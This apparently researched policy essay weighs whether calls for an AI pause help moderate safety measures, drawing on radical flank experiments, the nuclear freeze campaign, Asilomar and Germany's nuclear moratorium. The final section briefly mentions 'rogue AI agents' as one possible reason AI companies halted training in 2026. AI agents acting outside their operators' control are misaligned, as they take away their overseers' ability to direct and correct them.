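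Sociologists use the term "radical flank effect" for the change that a movement's extreme wing makes to support for its moderate wing. The effect is negative when radicals discredit moderates by association, and positive when they strengthen the moderates' bargaining position (Vox, 2017). A positive effect would matter to someone who thinks a pause would be harmful but wants mandatory testing, because the call for a pause could then help bring about that testing.

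In a radical flank effect, one group makes an extreme demand and a different group gets a concession. Two similar effects are easy to mistake for it. First, a loud campaign can get people to think about a subject they had ignored, even if the movement has no moderate wing to benefit. When Extinction Rebellion blocked central London for ten days, the share of people in Britain who named the environment among the country's most important issues rose from about 18 to 28 per cent, according to Waging Nonviolence's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022). Second, a negotiator may open with a high demand, planning to give it up later, but in that case the same person makes both requests.

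### Donations to civil rights groups

The sociologist Herbert Haines introduced the term in a study of the American civil rights movement. He tested the common belief that black radicals had harmed the moderates by provoking a white backlash. He collected the incomes of seven organisations between 1952 and 1970, from the cautious National Urban League to the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, and looked at how much came from outside supporters such as churches, foundations, companies and the government. If radicals were harming the moderates, those supporters should have given the moderates less.

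Donations to the civil rights movement rose five to seven times overall, according to Waging Nonviolence. Most of the new money came from wealthy white donors, and moderate groups received the larger share. The outside income of the two most radical groups fell after 1965. Haines also pointed out that Congress passed the Civil Rights Act and the Voting Rights Act during a racial crisis, and that both met demands the moderates had been making for years.

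The figures are less reliable than their fame suggests. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, notes that 46 per cent of the income data was estimated or missing. Haines gave the Black Muslims and the Black Panthers some of the credit for making moderates acceptable, yet neither is among the seven organisations. Donors in the 1960s also had many other reasons to give, including television pictures of the police attacking peaceful marchers. Haines showed that moderates can prosper while radicals are active, which is good evidence that a backlash isn't inevitable, but he couldn't show how much of the money was given because of the radicals.

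Chenoweth and Schock (2017) mention that American employers became willing to negotiate over the eight-hour day only after more radical socialist unions had organised. They also cite research on the anti-abortion movement, in which moderate groups could benefit from the extreme rhetoric of stricter groups but had to distance themselves once those groups used violence. The anti-abortion case is closer to the AI debate, where the extreme wing differs from the moderates mostly in what it says.

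### Experiments with invented groups

It's hard to tell from history whether radicals help or hurt moderates, because radicals may turn to desperate measures when moderates are already winning. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using invented groups. Each participant read about one campaign group, whose demands and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group, described the same way to everyone.

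The first experiment had 1,116 participants and concerned animal rights. The first group wanted either better conditions on factory farms or an end to all use of animals. It either marched peacefully, or blocked traffic and poured blood over meat lorries, with some members advocating violence. The second experiment had 1,656 participants and concerned the climate. Its first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over fifteen years or to end all use of fossil fuels within one year. It either marched, or damaged property and threw stones at employees' cars. The table shows average support for the moderate group.

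| What the first group was like | Animal rights (7-point scale) | Climate (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Mild demand, peaceful tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Radical demand, peaceful tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Mild demand, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical demand, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics raised support for the moderate group in both experiments, from 5.01 to 5.25 in the first and from 69.3 to 73.2 in the second, averaged over the two kinds of demand. Both gains were small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants who had read about stone-throwers thought the moderate group less extreme, identified with it more and were slightly more willing to sign its petition. Republicans and Democrats reacted similarly.

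Radical demands had no reliable effect on support for the moderates. This finding matters most for a pause because a typical pause campaign combines a drastic demand with lawful tactics, which most closely matches the second row of the table. Support there is a little higher than in the first row, but with a few hundred people in each group, a difference that small could easily be chance. The researchers suspect that the public treats a group's demands as talk and its tactics as evidence of what the group is really like.

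In the animal rights experiment, demanding an end to all use of animals cut support for the group making the demand from 4.46 to 2.53, twice the loss caused by radical tactics. If this carries over to AI, a drastic demand makes its advocates unpopular and does little for anyone else.

The flank effect may not carry over to calls for a pause, because a pause isn't as unpopular as giving up meat. In an August 2023 poll, 58 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause, and a group that asks for what most people already support can't make groups asking for milder rules look moderate by comparison. The demand does sound extreme to legislators and company executives; senators, for example, called a data centre moratorium idiotic. So if a call for a pause has a flank effect, we should expect to find it more among legislators and executives than among the public, and Simpson and colleagues studied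 only the public.

Their design also favoured a positive result, as they acknowledge. Participants read about the two groups within minutes of each other, which made the contrast easy to see. Someone who sees a protest on television and hears about a testing bill three months later may remember only that "AI safety people" were shouting in the street. The experiments also left out opponents, who in real politics try hard to persuade people that the moderates and the radicals are the same people.

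### Just Stop Oil, and a French experiment that disagrees

In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London, for most of a week. Social Change Lab, a non-profit that studies protest, had heard about the plan and surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests. It surveyed 1,415 of them again afterwards to see whether the protests had changed their opinions of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate organisation.

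Support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent. That rise proves little by itself, because the COP27 climate summit took place at the same time and filled the news. People whose awareness of Just Stop Oil increased most also tended to become most favourable towards Friends of the Earth, which is better evidence. Each extra point of awareness went with a rise of 0.14 points in identification with Friends of the Earth and 0.09 points in support for it. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues later published the results in a journal as *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024).

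Average awareness rose by only 0.21 points, since nearly everybody had already heard of Just Stop Oil. Multiplying this by 0.09, the size of the association, gives about 0.02 points of extra support, roughly a third of the small total rise of 0.06. Even if the whole association is causal, most of the rise came from the summit or something else. Asking about both organisations together may also have prompted people to compare them.

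Support for climate policies didn't also increase, which is a problem for anyone who wants milder rules. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil were, if anything, slightly less likely to move towards those policies (estimate −0.05, which could be chance). There were signs that both sceptics and supporters had become firmer in their views. A protest can therefore help a moderate organisation recruit members without making its bill more likely to pass.

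In the largest experiment, extreme protest did not benefit a more moderate group. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a survey in which 8,001 people, representative of the French population, read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The more extreme the action, the more it reduced support for the activists, willingness to join the movement and support for measures such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies.

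Smaller studies have had mixed results. Joly found in a survey experiment that people dislike obstructive climate protests but that the protests don't significantly change support for the activists' goals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, that came to a similar conclusion. By contrast, the Stanford Graduate School of Business reports six experiments, on causes from animal rights to opposition to Donald Trump, in which extreme protests made people identify less with the cause. Willer and Feinberg ran those experiments and later found the positive flank effect with Simpson. *The Radical Flank*, by Dasch, Bellm and colleagues, reports two experiments with different results. A radical wing raised support for the moderates among 485 participants in Britain, but among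 455 Americans its only effect was to lower support for the radicals.

Extreme tactics usually make the people who use them unpopular, sometimes help a moderate organisation a little, and rarely increase support for its policies. These effects are much smaller than the harm some moderates fear or the benefit some campaigners promise. But nearly all of this evidence is about tactics, so it may not apply to a demand such as a pause.

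### Bill McKibben and the climate debate

In the 2010s the American campaigner Bill McKibben and his organisation 350.org called on universities and other institutions to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman, both then at the University of Michigan, used computer analysis of news coverage to study how this demand affected the American climate debate.

The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate* calls the campaign's objective "largely impossible to fulfill" but argues that its main effect was indirect, because it widened the debate and made more moderate ideas viable. Hoffman, quoted in the University of Michigan's *A seemingly symbolic action shifted the climate change debate*, said few journalists had been writing about cap-and-trade (a market in permits to pollute) or stranded assets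 (oil and coal reserves that may become worthless) before the campaign brought attention to them.

This is the most encouraging precedent for someone who calls for a pause in the hope of getting something else. The demand was drastic, the tactics were mostly lawful, and milder policies benefited. The gain was more attention to ideas rather than more goodwill towards a particular group, so it is closer to a shift in what people will discuss than to the contrast Simpson and colleagues measured.

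The economists whose ideas gained ground were talking about financial risk, as McKibben was. A call to pause AI might similarly draw attention to licensing or pre-release tests, which also treat the next model as a possible danger, but it would probably do less for a technical proposal about how companies should store model weights. A demand can also be too radical to have this effect. The version of the article at Resilience adds that campaigns that blamed capitalism itself did less to shape the debate.

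The other limit is that Schifeling and Hoffman measured what newspapers discussed, not whether policies were adopted, and the United States still has no national carbon price. Getting a policy into the newspapers matters when few people have heard of it, but mandatory testing of AI models was already a familiar idea by late 2026, so a demand for a pause can do less to make it known.

### Asking for something large first

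People who defend an extreme demand often compare it to haggling. Psychologists have tested a version of this tactic, the door-in-the-face technique, since 1975, when Robert Cialdini and colleagues had assistants ask students at Arizona State University for a favour. According to SPSP's *Do social psychology findings persist over time?*, the assistants asked 72 students to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours, but first asked some of them to volunteer at a detention centre two days a week for two years, which those students refused. Half of those who refused then agreed to the zoo trip, compared with about one in six of those who heard only the small request.

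The result has held up better than many from that period. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, repeated the experiment with 410 people at the University of Cologne and found almost the same pattern. They favour Cialdini's explanation that the person asking seems to have made a concession, so the other person feels obliged to make one in return.

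That explanation weakens the analogy with AI. When a pause campaign asks for a halt and a think tank then asks for safety tests, nobody has made a concession, because the campaign still wants a halt and the think tank never wanted one. In a second experiment in 1975, Cialdini and colleagues had one person make the large request and a different person make the small one, and the advantage disappeared. The technique might work for a single organisation that asks for a pause and then settles for tests, but its members might see that as a betrayal.

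Medical Xpress (2012) reports that the door-in-the-face technique, making a large request before a smaller one, gets people to agree to donate much more reliably than it gets them to hand over the money. There has been a similar gap between the voluntary commitments AI companies make and what they do. UT Austin's *Popular Door-in-the-Face Persuasion Strategy Can Sometimes Backfire, Study Shows* (2013) describes research in which asking only for the smaller thing could work better.

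Passing a law differs from persuading a student in more basic ways. The student decides alone, on the spot, and loses an afternoon at most. A testing law has to get through committees, two chambers and a president, while companies that may lose billions pay lobbyists to stop it. A senator who felt guilty about refusing a pause could forget the feeling in the months before the vote on testing, and would still have to explain that vote to party leaders and donors.

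### Holly Elmore's case for pressure from outside

Holly Elmore made the fullest argument for public campaigning in the 2023 forum debate. She had worked in animal advocacy, where she saw a division of labour that she thought AI safety lacked. Some groups negotiate with meat companies or help them invest in alternatives, while others shame the same companies in public or break into farms at night to film the animals. The companies make voluntary promises because the alternative is worse for them. She said that even the Humane League, which AI researchers often cite as a model of pragmatic campaigning, holds protests and benefits from having more radical groups around it.

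In AI, by contrast, nearly everybody was working on the inside, taking jobs at AI companies or quietly advising governments. Elmore argued that a public demand for a pause would make their proposals look less controversial. It would also change the starting point of the discussion. When the default is that companies build whatever they like, somebody has to justify every safety rule. Starting from the position that nobody builds a dangerous system would instead require companies to show that theirs is safe.

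She later complained that critics treat a pause campaign as a gamble on total victory. She called it "a strategy that works at all doses." On this view, a small campaign wins a few testing rules, a larger one wins licensing, and the largest wins a treaty. Someone in that discussion asked what PauseAI had won so far and what it had cost. The question is reasonable, because a strategy that works at all doses should produce some results even when the campaign is small.

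Elmore wants a global pause, so for her more advocacy for one is always good. Someone who thinks a pause would be harmful might still find a small campaign worth having, but a large enough one would bring about a pause, and nobody can stop a campaign from growing once it reaches the right size.

The main reply to her is that such pressure helps only when better policy means stricter policy. Suppose Congress is considering two testing laws that would cost companies the same. One makes them publish scores on a fixed set of alignment tests, and the other lets independent inspectors see how they trained the model. The first gives companies a reason to train their models for the tests, while inspectors under the second might catch them doing so. A crowd outside the Capitol makes both laws more likely to pass but doesn't help legislators choose between them, and the first is much easier to explain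 on a placard. If most of the value depends on such details, moving the whole debate towards strictness achieves less than it seems to.

Elmore answered that campaigners supply the general aim of a law, while specialists work out its exact wording. Legislators will rewrite any proposal, so she preferred a demand that would be hard to misread in a harmful way, and she thought "regulate AI" was far easier to misuse than "pause AI". This division of labour is plausible as long as specialists are involved from the start of drafting, but it works less well if legislators write the law in a hurry to satisfy an angry public.

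Others on AI safety forums expected the demand to hurt the moderates directly. In a discussion of why more people didn't support PauseAI, one of them argued that a call for a pause makes its author sound unreasonable and lets listeners "comfortably ignore your other opinions." Another thought that someone who is refused a pause can't then ask for anything else. Cialdini found the opposite, and there is evidence against it as a general rule, since sixty British parliamentarians signed PauseAI's letter about Google's missing safety document without having to endorse a pause. The worry about sounding unreasonable applies better to individuals, because a company that dismisses a researcher's call for a pause may also discount that researcher's other advice.

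### Shlegeris on working as a moderate

In a 2025 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, compared how being a radical or a moderate affects a person's thinking. He works on relatively cheap precautions that AI companies might be willing to adopt, so his audience is mostly well-informed people, who notice when he gets something wrong. Radicals have to win over many people who know little about the subject, so they have less reason to learn details such as how office politics differs between companies. He thought radicals often saw the companies as faceless villains, but accepted that moderates risk becoming too friendly with the companies they work with.

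A PauseAI volunteer who had left a career in machine learning replied that Shlegeris's description didn't match his experience. He said the group's campaign against Google DeepMind had concerned particular broken commitments, and the organisers had thought about how the company's staff would feel. But he agreed that some campaigners were angrier than he was, and admitted that he found it hard to have two-way conversations with people at the leading companies, which he called a trade-off. Another commenter called the description a strawman of thoughtful radicals.

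His concession supports Shlegeris on this point. If people who campaign lose their access to the companies, the same people can't easily do both jobs. The radicals' pressure is supposed to make the moderates' detailed knowledge useful, so a movement whose experts all became campaigners would have no moderates left for that pressure to help. The volunteer himself thought that radicals prepare an audience for moderates, though he said he campaigned for a pause because he believed in it. The possible help to moderates only made him worry less about the harm he would do if he was wrong.

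### When the effect is likely to help

Moderates benefit only if people can tell them apart from the radicals, and in AI this is harder than insiders think. In one forum discussion, a participant criticised PauseAI because protesters had interrupted a talk and called the speaker a murderer. The participant later corrected the comment, because the protesters were from Stop AI, a separate group whose founders Elmore had removed from PauseAI for wanting to break the law. If a regular reader of the forum can confuse the two groups, voters are unlikely to distinguish either from a think tank with "AI safety" in its name.

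Open disagreement can show how moderates differ from people demanding a pause. *Are You One of Those Women?* (2015), a study of the Texas women's movement from the late 1950s to the early 1970s, found that conflict between its groups could contribute to a helpful flank effect as they sought an equal rights amendment to the state constitution. By this reasoning, a moderate who publicly explains why a pause is a bad idea may do more for a testing law than one who stays silent. That suits people who oppose a pause, since they can say what they think. But opponents of regulation will argue that every testing law is really a pause, and moderates need a convincing answer.

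The effect on moderates also depends on whether the radicals stand out for their tactics or their goals. The experiments provide little evidence that a drastic demand from lawful campaigners much changes the public's view of moderates, and stronger evidence that disruptive tactics do. It would still be reckless for pause campaigners to turn to property damage, because the French results point the other way, the known benefits are small, and violence tends to harm the moderates too. Few moderates would want campaigners to take that risk after the firebomb at Sam Altman's house.

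The moderates also need a specific proposal ready. McKibben's campaign drew attention to policies that economists had already worked out. Similarly, an official who is alarmed by a call for a pause and wants to do something less drastic can adopt a testing bill only if somebody has drafted one.

Because climate protests are an imperfect guide, the best evidence would come from an experiment on AI. Participants would read about a group that demands either a pause or published safety reports, and that either marches or blocks offices, as in Simpson's design. A few days later, they would say whether they support a particular bill on mandatory testing, proposed by a different group. Some would first see an industry advertisement claiming that both groups want to shut AI down. Detecting an effect as small as Simpson's would take about 800 people in each comparison group, and detecting one as small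 as the apparent effect of a radical climate demand would take about 4,000. The researchers should also ask legislative staff the same questions, since staff have far more say over whether the bill passes, though they are much harder to recruit.

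## What did the nuclear freeze campaign and other calls for a halt achieve?

Experiments can measure how opinions change over a few weeks, but we need history to see how a campaign affects a government over several years. The closest precedent is the American campaign for a nuclear freeze in the early 1980s. Many arms control experts doubted that a freeze was wise, and the United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on one. But *The Nuclear Freeze*, from the National Academies, reports that some of the doubters endorsed it anyway because they thought it would push President Ronald Reagan into arms talks. Someone who calls for an AI pause without wanting one similarly hopes that the call will push governments toward a different policy.

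### The demand and the doubts about it

The defence researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the freeze campaign's founding document in 1980. Peace groups had been asking the United States alone to stop building nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if they asked both superpowers to stop. Her text demanded an immediate, mutual halt to testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with the missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them.

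Support grew quickly. In March 1982, 159 of 180 town meetings in Vermont backed a freeze. On 12 June, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. That autumn, voters approved a freeze in nine of the ten states that held a referendum. By the campaign's own count, 11.6 million people voted for a freeze and 7.9 million against (Santese 2023, *The SDI*). In 1983 polls, an average of 72 per cent of Americans favoured a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

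Congress was less committed. In August 1982 the House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by 204 votes to 202. In May 1983 it passed one by 278 to 149, but opponents had added so many amendments that both sides claimed victory, and the resolution was not binding. The Senate then set aside a similar proposal. Twenty days after the House backed the freeze, it approved money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, by 239 to 186, as Voteview's *98th Congress > House > Vote 123* (1983) records. At least eighty members must have voted for both, even though a freeze would have stopped the MX.

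The experts' doubts were serious. Some supporters of the 1970s arms treaties thought a freeze would take years to negotiate and would distract from SALT II, which both countries had signed but the Senate had not ratified. A freeze would also not shrink the existing arsenals. Reagan said the Soviet Union was ahead and a freeze would keep it there. The physicist Harold Lewis (1983) objected that a freeze did nothing to prevent war between the nuclear powers, which he saw as the way to prevent nuclear war.

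Other experts supported a freeze. The Federation of American Scientists' *Reagan Administration Confronts the Freeze and a Rising Popular Consciousness* (1982) lists supporters such as William Colby, a former head of the CIA, and Paul Warnke, who had negotiated SALT II. The federation also expected the mere proposal to have effects. For example, it thought the United States and the Soviet Union would be more willing to observe SALT II's limits if a freeze seemed possible. Less than two months later Reagan, who had campaigned against SALT II, promised not to undercut it. This was what the federation had forecast, though he may have had other reasons.

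### What changed in Washington

Reagan began to talk differently about nuclear war soon after the freeze reached Congress. In October 1981 he had suggested that a nuclear war might stay limited to Europe. Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced their freeze resolution on 10 March 1982, and on 17 April Reagan told radio listeners that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". He said "I'm with you" to people who protested against nuclear war.

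White House papers make it hard to believe this was a coincidence. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* quotes a memo from that April in which national security adviser William Clark wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". An assistant to the chief of staff argued that officials had to borrow the campaign's language to win over any of its supporters. The administration set up a group to counter the freeze, and according to Santese, the group wanted Reagan to show that he was as worried about nuclear war as ordinary citizens were.

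The campaign provoked harsher language too. In November 1982 Reagan claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start it, although the FBI had no evidence that the Soviet Union was running it. He called the Soviet Union an evil empire in March 1983 while urging evangelical Christians to reject the freeze.

Public pressure is also credited with bringing arms talks forward. Reagan had wanted to build up American forces first and then negotiate from strength. Santese argues that public pressure forced him to announce his proposal for strategic arms talks (START) before the build-up was complete. He announced it on 9 May 1982, sixteen months after taking office, and the talks opened in June. Knopf (2004), in *Did Reagan Win the Cold War?*, agrees that they began earlier than the administration had intended. He also says that when the Soviet side broke off talks in late 1983, officials worked to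 restart them as soon as possible.

But the early talks were largely for show. Reagan proposed cuts in land-based missiles, where the Soviet Union had more to lose, and the journalist Strobe Talbott joked that START should have been called STALL. The negotiators reached no agreement in Reagan's first term. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright, 2022) argues that members of Congress, under pressure from freeze supporters at home, then demanded a more moderate American position, and that the two sides slowly became more flexible. The two countries signed a START treaty in 1991.

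### The treaty of 1987

NATO planned to station new medium-range American missiles in Western Europe in response to Soviet ones, and huge crowds there protested. In November 1981 Reagan offered to cancel the American missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its own, an offer known as the zero option. That evening a State Department official, Richard Burt, told the activist Mary Kaldor that the idea had come from the protesters' banners, according to History News Network. Santese writes that the administration knew Moscow would refuse and wanted to make Soviet leaders look unreasonable.

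The Soviets did refuse, and their negotiators walked out when the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985. He and Reagan outlined a deal at a summit in Reykjavik in October 1986, and in December 1987 they signed a treaty very close to the zero option. The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles under the treaty.

So an offer that officials had made largely for show became a treaty once the other side accepted it. This is a reason not to dismiss every insincere concession. An AI company might similarly promise to pause if all its rivals do, expecting that they never will. If the rivals then agreed, the company would find it embarrassing to back out.

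It is less clear that the freeze campaign deserves credit for the treaty. The banners belonged to European protesters, who were demanding something other than a freeze. A freeze in 1982 would also have kept the American missiles out of Europe while leaving the Soviet ones in place. The Nation's *How We Ended the Cold War* summarises the view of Reagan's admirers that deploying the American missiles helped force Moscow to make concessions. If they are right, the treaty was possible only because Reagan had refused the freeze. The campaign could still have helped by getting him to negotiate, in which case calling for a freeze did good even though a freeze would have done harm. But this is only one reading, since Gorbachev might have given up the Soviet missiles even without the American deployments.

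### Did the campaign help to produce Star Wars?

On 23 March 1983, a week after the House began debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI, or "Star Wars"), a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. By the end of the century it had cost more than $60 billion without producing a working system, according to the Center for History and New Media. The Reykjavik summit, where Reagan and Gorbachev had discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons, broke down over SDI. If Reagan launched SDI to outflank the freeze campaign, the campaign bears much of the responsibility for that expense and for the summit's failure.

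Some backers of missile defence saw it as a way to counter the freeze movement. The physicist Edward Teller wrote to Reagan in July 1982 that the technology would be "a uniquely effective reply" to people who wanted a freeze. A writer at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, predicted that missile defence would turn the movement "inside out". Time's *How Reagan Became a Believer* reports that Robert McFarlane, then Clark's deputy, promoted the idea inside the White House partly because the freeze was gaining ground in Congress. The journalist Frances FitzGerald, whom Santese cites, argued that SDI was mainly a way to regain popularity at home and win over part of the movement.

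George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, gives a different origin for Reagan's missile defence plan in memoirs reproduced by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. Edward Teller had briefed Reagan on missile defence in 1967. In 1979 Reagan visited the military command centre inside Cheyenne Mountain and was shocked to learn that the country could track an incoming missile but not stop it. Republicans promised research on missile defence in their 1980 platform, and a small group was secretly working on it in the White House by September 1981, months before the administration took the freeze seriously.

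Both accounts can be true. Reagan had the idea before the campaign began, but the campaign probably influenced when and how he announced it. McFarlane had wanted to go slowly, while the president's political advisers wanted a large new idea for his next defence speech. If the campaign only hurried a programme that Reagan would have started anyway, it bears little of the blame. If it made the programme ten percentage points more likely, it added $6 billion to the expected cost.

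The announcement damaged the campaign, whatever prompted it. Shultz thought it gave the administration a strong argument against the freeze, because many Americans found a shield more appealing. Gallup stopped polling on the freeze after September 1984. That November Reagan, who by then sounded like a peace candidate, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported a freeze.

### Who deserves the credit

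Wittner claims the most for the campaign, arguing that it had achieved its aims by the early 1990s. His evidence is mostly later statements by people in power. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart" of their defence programme. Shultz remembered Reagan saying in late 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose abolishing all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his new thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. In a discussion at the Wilson Center, a retired American arms negotiator and a government historian broadly accepted Wittner's thesis but disagreed on important points.

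Still, Wittner gives the campaign too much credit. It called for an immediate halt, but both countries kept building weapons for most of the decade and stopped as the Soviet Union was collapsing.

Historians who credit American strength, such as Hal Brands, William Inboden and John Gaddis, rely on two secret directives that Reagan's staff drew up in 1982 and early 1983. These set out a strategy of building up forces, containing Soviet power, encouraging change inside the Soviet bloc and negotiating. The Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan* adds that Reagan had outlined most of his conciliatory speech of January 1984 years before he gave it. If negotiation was always part of the plan, talks would probably have begun eventually even without the marches.

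The historian Melvyn Leffler doubts that the build-up mattered much. *Ronald Reagan and the Cold War* (2018) contrasts the directives with a memo from November 1983, which records senior officials agreeing not to seek military superiority or the collapse of the Soviet system. Gorbachev later said that his government had not been afraid of SDI, and his closest aide thought the American build-up may have played no part in Soviet decisions. Leffler concedes that other Soviet officials said the opposite. He gives most of the credit to Gorbachev and some to Reagan's horror of nuclear war. That horror also weakens the case for the campaign, because a president who already wanted to abolish nuclear weapons needed less pushing.

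Knopf gives American pressure only part of the credit, because four men led the Soviet Union while Reagan was president and only Gorbachev responded to the pressure with reform. But he argues that Gorbachev would have found it harder to persuade his colleagues if the United States had still been talking about winning a nuclear war. Knopf also thinks that Reagan's softer tone helped to calm Soviet fears of a surprise attack. The timing casts some doubt on this, because those fears peaked in autumn 1983, a year and a half after the radio address.

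The evidence that the campaign had an influence is strongest for what Reagan said and fairly strong for when talks began. It is much weaker for the treaties, which needed a willing Soviet leader. A memo about how to calm the public is good evidence that the campaign affected speeches, but not that it led anyone to give up missiles. Cortright does point to some smaller results. A parallel campaign helped cut the number of MX missiles from 200 to 50, and Congress eventually stopped funding nuclear tests, which the freeze would have halted.

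### When biologists stopped their own work

The call for a halt that people most often cite as a success worked quite differently. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxin-making abilities that such bacteria did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria.

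Scientists obeyed the call, as far as anybody knows. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety rules, which would be stricter for experiments likely to be more dangerous. For some experiments, researchers would have to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents did not happen.

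Berg and his colleagues wanted the halt they called for, and they could carry it out because they and their readers were the people doing the experiments. They didn't need to frighten a government into doing something else. So Asilomar shows that a short halt can work and then end, but it provides little evidence about whether calling for a halt can be good when the halt itself would be harmful.

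Even the people who made this call did not fully control what followed. In 1976, with the public now alarmed about the technique, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT for three months, then extended the halt for three more. After a panel of residents studied the question, the city let the work go ahead in early 1977 under its own rules.

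### Germany's three months

Matthew Barnett cites Germany's nuclear moratorium as an example of a temporary halt that lasted. In March 2011, days after the Fukushima accident, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut down for three months. None restarted. By the end of June, parliament had voted to close every reactor by 2022. The last three shut in April 2023, slightly late because of an energy crisis.

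An opponent of a long AI pause should fear that a temporary halt will become permanent, as Germany's did, but Germany was unusually ready to make that change. An earlier government had passed a 2002 law to phase out nuclear power. Merkel's government had extended the reactors' lives only in late 2010, and the moratorium suspended that extension. Germany also had one of the strongest anti-nuclear movements in the world, whose members had already wanted a permanent exit. Two weeks into the moratorium, the Greens won enough votes in a state election to lead a German state for the first time.

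An AI pause would have no earlier ban to fall back on. But some of its campaigners would be happy for it never to end, and that may matter more than the length written into the law. A government that orders a six-month halt under pressure from these campaigners will face them again when it expires.

When rivals are competing, a temporary halt may be more likely to collapse than to become permanent. Germany lost little to its neighbours by closing reactors, but a country that paused AI alone would fall behind its rivals. The 1958 halt to nuclear tests, another of Barnett's examples, ended in 1961 when the Soviet Union broke it, and the United States resumed testing two weeks later. The 1963 treaty then banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but both countries went on testing underground.

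### How far the comparison with AI goes

The freeze campaign resembles the call for an AI pause. Both make a demand simple enough to fit on a placard. Critics of both have objected that a halt would help a dangerous rival, and campaigners have answered by asking the rivals to stop together. In both cases, some experts who share the campaigners' worry have considered a halt the wrong remedy.

The freeze campaign's opponent was a president who needed votes and could offer words and talks without giving up much. AI companies don't stand for election, and they have more to lose than the White House did, since a freeze would have cancelled some weapons programmes but a pause would stop the companies' main business. Arms makers had a similar interest in the 1980s, but officials, whose own policy was under attack, led the fight against the freeze. A call for an AI pause could still work through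 politicians, as the freeze did, but it would need comparable numbers of supporters, and no one has yet brought a million people onto the streets to call for a pause.

A nuclear freeze would not have taken away anything American voters used every day. They got no benefit from one more warhead, whereas more than a billion people use AI and many have savings invested in it. The superpowers could already destroy each other several times over, so falling slightly behind was less frightening than it would be in an AI race, where the leader might gain a decisive advantage.

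The 2023 letter resembled Asilomar in form, because in both cases experts asked their colleagues to postpone a narrow class of work while they wrote safety rules. But most of its signatories did not run a large AI company and had no such work to stop. The staff who petitioned for a slowdown in July 2026 were closer to Berg's position, since they build the models. But they addressed governments, and a company can replace an engineer who stops work. In 1974 the work was mostly in universities, and hardly anyone had a financial stake in the next experiment.

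Reagan used the freeze campaign's fear of nuclear war to sell SDI, a new weapons programme. AI campaigners seldom discuss the danger that a government today might respond to fear of AI in a similar way, by funding a crash programme to build a "safe" superintelligence before anyone else does. The more frightening the campaign had made AI sound, the easier it would be to sell such a programme.

The freeze campaign also had more time. Nearly eight years passed between Forsberg's founding document and the 1987 treaty, and the campaign had to wait five of those years for Gorbachev to take power. On the same timetable, a campaign that began with the March 2023 letter would get its first treaty in late 2030.

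## What have AI companies done since 2023, and did the calls for a pause cause it?

Campaigners for an AI pause have not yet won a treaty, but in 2026 companies began to hold back some of their own work. OpenAI stopped part of its model training for two weeks that summer, Anthropic stopped part of its own for several weeks, and in November Anthropic postponed training its next model until January. If calls for a pause caused this, they achieved something that few opponents of a pause would mind. But the companies may also have been responding to rogue AI agents, worried staff and concerns about their stock market listings.

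### After the 2023 letter

No AI company stopped training because of the Future of Life Institute's letter. Sam Altman said in April 2023 that the letter lacked technical detail about where to pause, and that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter came out.

AI companies took other steps on safety in 2023. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In July, their companies and four others promised the White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In September, Anthropic published a scaling policy, which tied its precautions to how capable its models were. The policy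 included a conditional commitment to pause, which Anthropic dropped in 2026. OpenAI published a similar policy in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

The timing alone doesn't show that the letter caused what companies did next. ChatGPT had come out four months earlier and quickly become one of the most popular products ever, so governments would have started asking companies about safety anyway. The companies had also thought about slowing down before the letter. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that the most advanced developers might at some point need to agree to limit how fast they increased the computing power used for new models. The letter quoted this passage and added, "We agree. That point is now." The research group that later became METR had also already tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release.

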